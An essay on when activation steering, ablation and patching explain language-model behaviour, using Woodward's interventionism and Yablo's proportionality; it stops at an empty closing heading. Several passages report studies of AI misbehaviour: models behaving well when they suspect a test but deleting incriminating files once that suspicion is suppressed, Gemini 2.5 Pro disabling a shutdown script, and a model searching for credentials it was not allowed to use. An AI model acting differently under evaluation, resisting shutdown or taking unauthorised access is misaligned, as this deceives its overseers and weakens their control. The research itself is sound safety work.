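# What makes a minimal activation intervention count as an explanation of model behaviour

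## Editing a model's activations and explaining by intervention

An activation intervention is a change that researchers make to the numbers inside a neural network while it runs, without changing its input or trained weights. In language models, such changes can have large effects that are easy to recognise. For example, adding one vector at one layer can turn measured prose into slang. Engineers use these edits to control models. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, also use them as evidence. If changing an internal quantity changes the behaviour, the quantity presumably has something to do with the behaviour, and the link seems closer if a very small change is enough. But a successful edit may show only that someone can push the model into a behaviour, without explaining how the model normally produces it. Similarly, a passenger can stop a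 car with the handbrake, but we learn little from this about how the car stops at traffic lights.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each compute a vector of numbers at every token position. This vector is the model's activation at that layer and position.

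Most work on editing activations relies on a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer then "reads" the stream by taking a linear projection of it, computes a result, and "writes" by adding that result back. *CircuitSteer* (2026) puts the update in one line:

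h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the stream at layer l, and F is what the layer's attention and feed-forward parts compute from it. The stream at any layer is therefore the embedding plus everything the earlier layers added. Attention moves information from one position's stream to another's.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there until a later layer writes its negative. An edit at layer 20 is thus available to every later layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream also has no privileged basis. One could rotate all its axes, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, so researchers mostly look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates, and hope that one of them tracks a property such as tone.

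### Adding, removing and patching

The commonest edit is steering, which adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a dose α, to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

To find v, researchers often run the model on pairs of contrasting examples, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and average the differences. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses this method, known as contrastive activation addition.

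The running example is an experiment from *A Universal Vibe?*, in which Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) steered the tone of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT between formal and informal. They took their steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 131,072. They looked for directions that were active more often when a word like "fire" or "sick" was used as slang than when it was used literally. Ten directions at layer 20 ranked near the top in English, Hebrew and Russian. The researchers averaged these ten, scaled the result to length one, and added it at layer 20 for every token the model generated, at six strengths from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal).

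Given "Yo, that party was...", the model wrote "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" with formal steering and "LIT last night!" with informal steering. A second language model scored every completion for formality from 0 to 1. In English, the correlation between dose and score was −0.51. In six languages not used to find the vector, mean formality fell from 0.548 at the lowest dose to 0.245 at the highest. The second model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62), so the overall trend is more reliable than small differences between doses. Above a dose of 100, the probability the model assigned to the text fell rapidly, so the experiment stopped there.

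Removal works the other way round. Given a direction r of length one, the edit measures how much of the activation lies along r and subtracts exactly that amount:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Subtracting the component of x = (3, 4) that lies along r = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies this subtraction at every layer and token position, so that the model cannot represent the direction anywhere in its residual stream. For tone, the same method would test whether a casual reply stays casual after the informal direction is removed.

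Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. Researchers first run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then run it on a "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation matters to the answer.

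Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the shift by the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. This is rescaled so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean one. To study tone, the two prompts could be the same letter with a formal and a casual greeting, and the two answers "regards" and "cheers". If "regards" leads by 4 points in the clean run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 1 after the patch, the patch has recovered 3 of the 6 points lost, or 0.5.

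### Three senses of "minimal"

Papers describe edits as small, sparse, targeted or minimal, but these terms don't always mean the same thing. An edit can be minimal in length, in the number of dimensions it changes, or in the number of places where it acts.

Raj notes that the dose α cannot be compared across layers or models, because the typical length of the residual stream varies with both. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unedited stream at that layer. For example, an added vector of length 10 is 20% of a stream of length 50 but 5% of a stream of length 200.

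The size of an edit depends on whether one counts dimensions or neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers edit: single neurons (individual coordinates), groups of neurons, directions not aligned with any one neuron, subspaces of several such directions, and whole layer outputs. An edit along one direction is one-dimensional but may change every neuron a little. "Sparse" usually refers to neurons, as in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), which cites evidence that restricting an edit to a subset of neurons can make steering more effective.

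Activations can be edited at different combinations of layer and token position. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) edits a single intermediate layer, and the remaining layers integrate the signal. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) adds its vectors at all layers, with one strength setting that gradually adjusts the target emotion.

A toy example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model has 32 layers and processes a text of 50 tokens. Its stream is four numbers wide and equals (3, 4, 0, 0), which has Euclidean length 5, wherever the edit acts.

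| Edit | Length at each place | Directions it can change | Neurons changed | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) once | 0.2 (4% of the stream) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Add (0, 0, 30, 0) once | 30 (600%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add (0.1, 0, 0, 0) everywhere | 0.1 (2%) | 1 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Patch in (2, 3, 1, 1) once | 2 (40%) | up to 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each of these edits is small by one measure and large by another. Adding 30 to one neuron changes as few neurons as possible, but the addition is far larger than the original activation. Adding 0.1 everywhere looks negligible at each place, but the additions accumulate in the stream. If no layer cancels them, they sum to 3.2 at the top of the model, 64% of the original length. The patch changes one place, but it can move the stream in any direction, depending on which run supplies the new value. Removal at every layer and position affects a single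 dimension, but in the largest possible number of places.

An edit can be small in different ways, and each might support a different inference. A short edit suggests that the model was already close to behaving otherwise. An edit in few dimensions suggests that the behaviour depends on something compact, and an edit in few places suggests where that is located. Length alone has little effect. Raj tested 109 steering settings across four models, comparing each with 20 random directions of the same length. The learned directions shifted the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while the random ones left it almost unchanged. The effect therefore depends on the direction, though Raj adds that this does not make the direction the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

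### What an intervention has to be

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as formality from a model's activations, and probes often succeed. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the word from the ripples. Good enough instruments might recover the word, but the pond makes no use of it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to show that the model's output depends on it, researchers have to change the information and observe the effect on the output.

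The philosophical account behind this reasoning is interventionism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher of science James Woodward. The core idea is that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. "In the right way" needs spelling out. Someone who sets a barometer's needle after looking at the sky will find that the needle still goes with storms. Someone who gives patients a useless pill may find that they recover because they expected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that exclude such cases. For I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

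1. I must be the only cause of X, cutting X off from whatever normally sets it.
2. I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I must not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I must leave Y's other causes as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The pill violates condition 2, and the barometer violates condition 3. Patching and removal meet condition 1 because they fix the edited value regardless of the prompt. Strictly speaking, steering does not. If a formal prompt gives the activation a component of 4 along the informal direction and a casual prompt gives it 12, a dose of 10 yields 14 and 22, so the edited value still depends on the prompt. This is a minor defect, because on any one prompt, up to the first edited token, each dose fixes a definite value. Comparing two doses therefore gives a causal effect as the Stanford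 Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, which is the difference in Y between two settings of X against the same background. Condition 3 is easy to meet by using the same prompts at every dose, as Kialy and colleagues did. Steered words feed back into the model as input for the next word, but this does not violate condition 4, since the feedback lies on the path from the edit to the output.

Condition 2 is hard to apply because the same edit can meet it when X is a vector but fail it when X is the property a researcher names that vector after. If X is the entire residual stream at layer 20, the edit meets the condition, because it affects the text only through that vector. If X is *informality*, the edit may also affect the text through other properties. Kialy and colleagues grant that slang and literal uses of a word can differ in topic, feeling and social stance as well as in register. About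 a tenth of their steered completions also switched out of the intended language, mostly into English. Their vector may therefore carry some chattiness or Englishness along with the informality, which may account for part of the fall in formality.

### Woodward's minimal criterion

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a deliberately weak test for causation. X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changes X from one value to another would thereby change Y from one value to another in B. A variable that passes is a difference-maker for Y. If raising the activation's component along the informal direction far above its usual value turns a formal completion casual on one prompt, and the change was a proper intervention, then that component is a difference-maker for tone on that prompt.

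Woodward also gives a stricter version, on which *every* intervention that changes X from the one value to the other must also change Y. X can pass the weaker test and fail the stricter one when it is described coarsely. Suppose X has just two values, "dose 100" and "any other dose". Moving from 100 to −150 and moving from 100 to 99 both change X from the first value to the second, but the former changes the tone a good deal and the latter should barely change it. Woodward regards the two versions as alternative ways of making causal claims more precise and works mostly with the weaker.

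Explanations that pass either test can still differ greatly in quality. For Woodward, an explanation displays a pattern of dependence, and it is deeper the more "what if things had been different" questions it answers. It has to display the pattern, not just imply it in principle. Richard Feynman, for example, helped to create the physics that governs electrons, from which superconductivity presumably follows, yet in the mid-1950s he said that he did not understand superconductivity. Language models are an extreme case, since anyone with the weights has a complete specification of the function that yields every output. Millière and Buckner think that such a description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

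By this standard, a single edit at a single dose explains very little, because it shows only what the model would have written if this component had been that much larger. The six doses of the tone experiment show what it would have written at several levels, with most of the change on the informal side. They don't show how the tone would have differed if the prompt had come from an employer instead of a friend. Woodward also judges causal claims by other virtues, including proportionality, which concerns the level of detail at which the cause is described, and stability, which concerns whether the relation holds when the background changes. Philosophers also discuss the virtue of specificity, which concerns how finely and selectively a cause controls its effect.

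### One output or a standing pattern

Gemma wrote "LIT last night!" because researchers had added a vector to its activations. That is a true causal explanation of one output, but the researchers already knew it. People nearly always want explanations of unedited outputs, such as why the model answered a particular email so casually, or why it tends to match the tone of whoever writes to it. The first question is about what philosophers call token causation, the causation of a single event, and the second is about type causation, the causation of a general pattern.

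For one unedited casual reply, removing the informal direction is the more informative edit. If the reply turns formal, the direction made a difference to it. If the reply stays casual, the result is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in genetics, where one gene complex produces a trait and a second, normally inactive, takes over if the first fails. Knocking out the first doesn't change the trait, even though the first was the actual cause. To detect the first complex's effect, a geneticist has to keep the second inactive while varying the first. An interpretability researcher who suspects a backup route has to do much the same.

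Explaining a standing pattern of behaviour requires testing many prompts and measuring how often the behaviour occurs without intervention. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, edited a direction in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that separates two of the model's ways of responding. Adding the direction raised one of them from 0% to 86% of responses, and removing it cut that response's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of equal length had no effect. The increase shows that the direction can produce the response, while the drop is evidence that it contributes to the response in the unedited model. Some other cause must account for the responses that remain after the direction is removed.

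Some designs reveal little about the model's unedited behaviour. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt asks for one tone, such as formal, and the edit supplies another, such as casual. The researchers kept only the prompts on which the unedited model leaned towards the requested tone, so a switch to casual cannot be explained by the model already leaning that way. The design measures whether the edit can override an instruction, not what the model's tone depends on without the edit.

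### Four claims that one edit might support

After a successful edit, a researcher might claim any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The edit controls the behaviour.
2. The edited variable is a difference-maker for the behaviour.
3. The edited variable is a mediator between the input and the behaviour.
4. The edited variable is a variable in the model's own computation.

Control is a claim about the edit, namely that applying it changes the output in the intended way. The tone experiment establishes this for the range of doses it tested, and would do so even if no one knew what the vector represented.

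To call something a difference-maker, one has to name a variable and argue that the intervention changed the output through that variable. The four conditions are used to make this argument. The argument is easy for "the component along this vector at layer 20". For "informality", it has to account for the drift into English and for whatever else the vector carries. Comparison with random directions helps only partly, because it rules out general disturbance as the cause but not another specific feature carried by the vector.

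A mediator is an internal variable through which a change of input affects the output. Mueller and colleagues measure its importance by the indirect effect. With m for some measure of the output, x for the input, z₁ for the value the variable takes on x, and z₂ for an alternative value, the effect is

m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, with z set to z₂)

What the result shows depends on where z₂ comes from. If z₂ is the value that a casual prompt would have produced, the result bears on how much of the prompt's influence on tone passes through z. If a researcher chose the value, the result may describe a quantity that prompts never vary. Kialy and colleagues found that their directions are more active when the model reads slang, and that adding them makes the model write informally. Both findings are part of a case for mediation, but the experiment doesn't show that casual prompts get casual replies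 *because* they raise these components. Kialy and colleagues propose patching as a way to look for a shared causal pathway.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) say in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that an edit changes a model's computational state only when later computation uses the edited value according to what that state means. For example, if an activation holds a running total of 3 and the next instruction is to add 2, changing the total to 7 should produce 9. Raising the score of the word "nine" would give the same output without the model computing anything from the 7.

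The same doubt applies to tone. Roughly half of the core directions that Kialy and colleagues found favour informal words such as "dudes" and "vibes" when mapped directly onto the vocabulary, so the edit might work largely by making slang more probable. The Russian completions contained Russian slang, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because boosting only English words would have produced English. However, the completions do not yet show that later layers treat the value as a level of formality that determines the pronoun, greeting and verb form.

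## The view that successful control is enough

On the simplest view, an edit explains a behaviour if it reliably produces or removes that behaviour. If adding a vector makes replies casual, then the component along that vector explains casual replies, and it is pointless to ask whether the model "really" represents informality. Explicit defences of this view are hard to find, but it is still worth examining in full because the stricter views all add requirements to it, and those requirements need to be justified.

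### What an edit can show and a probe cannot

A probe can read a value that the model never uses, and more data from unedited runs may not expose this. Suppose an earlier layer detects that an email comes from a friend, raises the value at layer 20, and sets the tone by a separate route. Value and tone would then change together on every prompt. Editing the value can separate them because the researcher makes the change, so no earlier layer can have caused both that change and any change in tone that follows.

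Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran both kinds of test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived vectors for emotion concepts from stories in which a character feels the emotion. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The "blissful" component at the words naming an activity correlated with that activity's score at 0.71, and the "hostile" component at −0.74.

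Those are probe results, so the components might have correlated with the scores without affecting them. To test this, the researchers added an emotion vector at the words naming half of the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. For comparison, the scores for formatting data into tables and being trusted with something important differ by about 1,100 points. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked the original correlation (r = 0.85). The edits were not small, at half the average length of the residual stream across several layers, but they make it hard to maintain that the components have no effect on the scores.

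An experiment like this can also meet Woodward's minimal criterion by answering one question about what would have happened if things had been different. A defender of the control view can use this against every stricter view, arguing that a result that answers even one such question is already an explanation, if a thin one. On this argument, tracing the model's usual causal route or describing the cause at the right level of detail may make an explanation better, but neither is required.

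Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, link explanation and control even more closely. They regard support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, which show how organised parts produce a phenomenon. They also think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than look for a single true division. This gives the control view only limited support, because even if understanding a system lets people control it, they can also control it without understanding it, as most people do when they tune a radio.

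### Pragmatic interpretability

There is also a practical argument, stated most fully in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025. Their team had spent years trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and was disappointed with the progress. Sparse autoencoders left approximation errors that showed no sign of going away. Causal interventions also give unclear results, because other components of the network compensate for an edit.

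The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal towards making advanced AI go well. It then picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. If the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when someone tests them, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team says researchers should first try the methods that take the least effort, a policy it calls method minimalism.

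This programme gives more weight to evidence of control. Google DeepMind prefers the finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail over the claim that some autoencoder feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of being tested. The steering finding describes what the model does, whereas the claim about the feature depends on the researcher's own theoretical vocabulary.

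But the programme distinguishes control from explanation. Its leading example is a steering experiment at Anthropic, whose key result Google DeepMind describes as an application, "not about understanding". When a project aims at understanding, the team asks for a falsifiable prediction. In one of the team's own studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If so, stating which instruction took priority should remove the resistance. The researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. Although they edited the prompt rather than an activation, the edit explains something about the behaviour because a hypothesis about the cause had predicted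 its effect. A researcher who had found the same sentence by trial and error would have had the same control but much less of an explanation.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Anthropic experiment shows how much researchers can learn about a real model by controlling it. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company gave it scenarios that offer an opportunity for wrongdoing, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. On 100 of these "honeypot" prompts, the model never took the opportunity, but in more than 80% of its replies it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on that suspicion.

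Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to suppress the suspicion by changing the model's activations. They chose some sparse autoencoder features that seemed to represent things like fake or suspicious content, or living in a simulation. They made four more vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example one saying that the assistant is undergoing testing and one saying that it is talking with a user. They steered away from each vector in turn. As a control, they did the same with ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.

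| Test | Unedited replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every chosen vector made the model mention tests less often. Random features reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, which counts against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. This comparison is less informative for the four prompt-based vectors, because Anthropic did not scale them to the standard length. The most effective vectors produced the highest rate of misbehaviour, 8–9%, while most of the others produced 1–5% or none. Even at the highest rate, the edited model misbehaved slightly less often than its unedited predecessor,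 Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of the honeypots.

Anthropic offers several possible explanations for these numbers. The vectors may represent something about ethics as well as tests, so that steering away from them weakens both. The researchers think this unlikely, since neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' interpretations refer to good or bad conduct, but they cannot rule it out. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the written deliberation that usually precedes such an act. It may have defaulted to whatever action the scenario offered, or the steering may have slightly impaired its reasoning.

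On the control view, the work could have ended there, but Anthropic also asked whether the same features matter when nobody edits the activations. The researchers collected 1,000 replies to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned the test too often for the comparison to work. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features' activations only weakly predicted misalignment. The researchers concluded that the features account for a small, nonzero part of the variation in the model's behavior. This finding is far more modest than the steering result suggests, but it bears more directly on why the unedited model behaves as it does.

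Anthropic has since repeated the steering test on later models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it used random controls made from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing test-related vectors in an early version of that model again moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse it.

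### A success that explains almost nothing

An edit can work perfectly for reasons unconnected with how the model arrives at its answer. At the top of a language model, each word in the vocabulary has an output vector u. The word's score is the dot product of u with the final activation h. (Real models rescale h just before this step, which the example ignores.) Adding α times u to h gives a new score of

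u·(h + αu) = u·h + α‖u‖²

If u has length 2 and α is 1.5, the score rises by 1.5 × 4 = 6. The odds of that word against any word whose output vector is at right angles to u rise about 400-fold.

Suppose the word is "cheers", used to sign off an email. The edit acts along one direction, u, at one place in the model. Its effect on the word's score is exactly proportional to its size, and it works on every prompt. It easily beats a random control, since in a stream of 4,096 numbers a random vector of the same length would typically move the score by about 0.1. The component along u passes Woodward's test for a difference-maker, and the experiment shows what would have happened had that component been larger.

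Yet anyone can calculate the gain of 6 from the formula without running the model. An untrained network with random weights would show the same gain if its output vector for "cheers" had the same length. The edit takes place after the earlier layers have done whatever makes the model write "cheers" to a friend and "regards" to a lawyer, so someone who knew everything about the edit still could not predict which email gets which ending.

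A defender of the control view might accept this as a very thin explanation: the model wrote "cheers" because "cheers" had the highest score. But every word in the vocabulary has an explanation of the same form, and researchers could write them all down before training begins. The defender could instead exclude trivial edits. Google DeepMind does this in passing in a project on why models make things up about people and places they don't know, where the test was to find a "non-trivial" intervention that changed whether the model did so. This restriction is sensible, but explaining what makes an edit trivial requires looking at how the prompt sets the edited value or what the model does with it afterwards, so successful control is no longer the whole standard.

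Real steering vectors often have some of this trivial effect mixed in. Like about half of the informal directions in the tone experiment, the "desperate" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues directly raises the scores of matching words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". Their preference experiment is less open to this problem because they edited the activations at the words naming an activity and measured the scores of the answers "A" and "B" at a later position. A direct boost to word scores at one position doesn't carry over to another, so the effect must have passed through attention and further computation.

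Two edits can also produce the same result in ways that need different explanations. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had no permission to use. Anthropic steered the model with an autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code. Steering away from the feature reduced the searching because the model did its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced it, but because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. A researcher who counted only credential searches would record two successes. Either result alone would be misleading, since the first suggests that the feature causes the searching and the second that it prevents it. Anthropic suspects that the feature has both effects, making the idea of unsafe behaviour more salient at low strength and triggering a refusal at high strength.

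### What steering identifies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general account of how controlling a behaviour differs from explaining it. They apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to refusals, where a model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do certain activations go with refusing? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
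| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusals under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Probing is on the first rung and steering is on the second, so the control view is right that steering shows more than probing.

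According to Joshi and colleagues, steering evidence shows only that the distribution of outputs varies with the dose α. A researcher who says that the model "represents politeness" is also claiming that the vector corresponds to an internal variable the model uses to compute how polite to be. The vector might instead mix several concepts, be one of many vectors with the same effect, or act through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation never uses. To support the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector keep working on new kinds of prompt, affect little else, and combine with the rest of the computation as the hypothesis predicts.

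The ladder fits neural networks a little awkwardly. In medicine, the third rung is hard to reach because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with the same weights and random seed, and change only the edit. This directly tests whether the edit would have changed the reply, but it doesn't show what the edited variable represents. If subtracting a vector makes a reply rude, that doesn't show that the vector stands for politeness. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence singles out one answer or leaves several that fit equally well. For steering, identifiability seems to be the harder problem.

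### How often papers claim more than control

Researchers can easily move from "this vector changes the output" to "the model represents this concept" without noticing. To estimate how often they make this kind of step, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. "Correlates with" counted as the first rung, "mediates" as the second, and "encodes" or "represents" as the third. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) used wording from a higher rung than their method. The difference was one rung for 76 of these, typically because the paper described an intervention in the language of mechanism, and two rungs for the other 23.

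The percentage is uncertain. Seven language models repeated the classification, and their agreement on the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated its own classification with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims. The scheme treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". It also treats "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, though the phrase may just mean the circuit under discussion. Counting such conventional phrases as harmless lowers the original figure to 47%. The number of papers is also uncertain, since the accompanying data file has 57.

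The scheme is also inconsistent about the words most relevant here. The codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist in the same paper puts it on the first. "Controls" counts as a third-rung word, so a study reporting that a vector controls politeness would be classed as overclaiming, although steering does establish control according to the paper's own discussion of it. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a sign that the underlying findings are unreliable. It is better evidence that the field has no agreed way to report that an intervention changes a behaviour without seeming to claim that it explains how the behaviour works.

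### The pragmatist's reply

A pragmatist can accept all of this and ask why it matters. If a vector works on a well-chosen task, nobody is worse off for not knowing whether it corresponds to an internal causal variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if whatever produced the success also holds beyond the proxy. Two accounts of a model's internals may fit the proxy equally well but make different predictions about the target. Someone who relies on the proxy is therefore already assuming one of the accounts, even if they haven't stated it.

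Both sides cite the same episode. Google DeepMind had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues regard such failures as predictable, since the training data did not determine which features should carry over. Google DeepMind thinks the proxy task worked as intended, because the team learned from it that its hopes were misplaced and moved people to other work. Joshi and colleagues' theory seems to explain the problem that the task revealed.

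But a test can find only the failures that show up on the data at hand, and the team's main concern is future models that it cannot yet study. Google DeepMind recognises this danger and advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy might diverge from what they care about. The theoretical route is also limited, because its guarantees hold only under assumptions about the data that someone has to check. Joshi and colleagues concede that guarantees on the third rung are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

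How much explanation a pragmatist needs depends on the purpose of the intervention, and the honeypot experiment could serve two purposes. If the purpose is to stop the model from writing that it suspects a test, the output shows whether the steering worked, and the mechanism can stay unknown. An audit aims to learn how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind describes the steering as "revealing" a misalignment rate of roughly 8%, which implies that the misalignment was already there. That is correct only if the edit removed the suspicion and changed nothing else. A vector that also weakened the model's tendency to refuse could produce the same 8% on the same 100 prompts.

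## The view that the cause must be described at the right level of detail

Researchers who steer a model into misbehaving know exactly which numbers they changed, but may not know how to describe the cause. The cause could be the exact change to the activation, the loss of the model's suspicion that it is being tested, or a broader loss of caution. All three descriptions could be true of the same edit, but they lead to different predictions about what else would make the model misbehave. Philosophers who defend proportionality hold that a good explanation describes the cause in just enough detail to show what the effect depends on, without implying that it depends on anything else.

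### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992, and the literature still uses one of his original examples. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade and at no others, sees a scarlet target and pecks. "She pecked because it was red" seems a better explanation than "she pecked because it was scarlet", which leaves out that she would have pecked at crimson too. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue target.

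Yablo's precise definition, which Woodward restates, compares a cause with more general and more specific versions of itself. Red is a more general version of scarlet, and scarlet is a more specific version of red. A cause C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

1. for any more general version of C, if it had been present without C, E would not have happened;
2. for any more specific version of C, if C had been present without it, E would still have happened.

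Being red meets both conditions. Being scarlet fails the first, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was another shade of red. Being coloured fails the second, because she would not have pecked at a target of a colour other than red.

Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* uses this idea to defend the claim that mental states cause behaviour. Someone's pain fits their wince better than their exact brain state does, to the extent that they would still have winced if the same pain had come with a different brain state. This responds to the worry that the pain contributes nothing because the exact brain state already guarantees the wince. In a language model, the cause could similarly be described as an exact activation or as a coarser property such as informality.

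Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim that fails these conditions can still be true. In *The Seven Habits*, Yablo makes them necessary for causation, which implies that the target's being scarlet did not cause the pecking. Woodward thinks it did, but that "scarlet" explains the pecking less well than "red". On his account, proportionality is a virtue that true causal claims have to different degrees, and some philosophers have tried to quantify it.

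### Two counterexamples to a one-to-one match

In 2010, Woodward restated proportionality in terms of variables and their values. A causal claim should come as close as possible to an ideal with two parts:

- (a) It gives accurate information about when the effect would take its other values.
- (b) It gives only such information, so that every change in the value of the cause goes with a change in the effect.

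Parts (a) and (b) together require the values of the cause and the effect to match one to one. "Red" and "not red" match "peck" and "no peck". "Scarlet" and "not scarlet" fail part (a), because crimson is not scarlet and Sophie still pecks at it. A variable with a separate value for every shade fails part (b), because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, describes a variable that passes both parts but explains little. Its only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the match is perfect, but the variable leaves out crimson, green and every other colour. Anyone can construct such a variable for almost any effect by pairing the exact state that came before it with any single state that would have prevented it. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever it carries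 at least 20 grams on its back. "It pecked because the weight was 30 grams rather than 10" passes the test but omits the threshold. The 2010 formulation therefore gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet rather than cyan".

Shapiro and Sober (2012) object in *Against proportionality* that such requirements also exclude good explanations. Suppose the value of X determines the value of Y, and both X = 3 and X = 22 produce Y = 6. If X was in fact 3, it seems absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same result. A relationship is no less explanatory because Y rises and then falls as X increases. Shapiro and Sober were objecting to the demand that a cause include no more than the effect needs, but Woodward accepts that the example also counts against part (b).

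### Putting every possible cause into one

Franklin-Hall argues that exhaustivity, the requirement that a variable cover all the possibilities, goes too far as a repair for the scarlet-or-cyan problem. If Sophie would also peck when fed, tickled on the chin or electrically stimulated in the cerebellum, one could define a variable that is "on" if any of these things happens or the target is red, and "off" otherwise. This variable would match pecking one to one and cover more possibilities than colour alone.

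By this standard, the best explanation is that Sophie pecked because she saw a red target, or received food, or felt a tickle, or had a current running through her brain. We learn almost nothing from this about what actually happened. Franklin-Hall describes such explanations as so high-level that they cause "explanatory hypoxia". The objection applies widely, since most events could have happened in several ways. For example, a doctor treating a vomiting patient wants to know whether the cause was whisky or salmonella, since either can make a person vomit.

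### Woodward's 2018 reformulation

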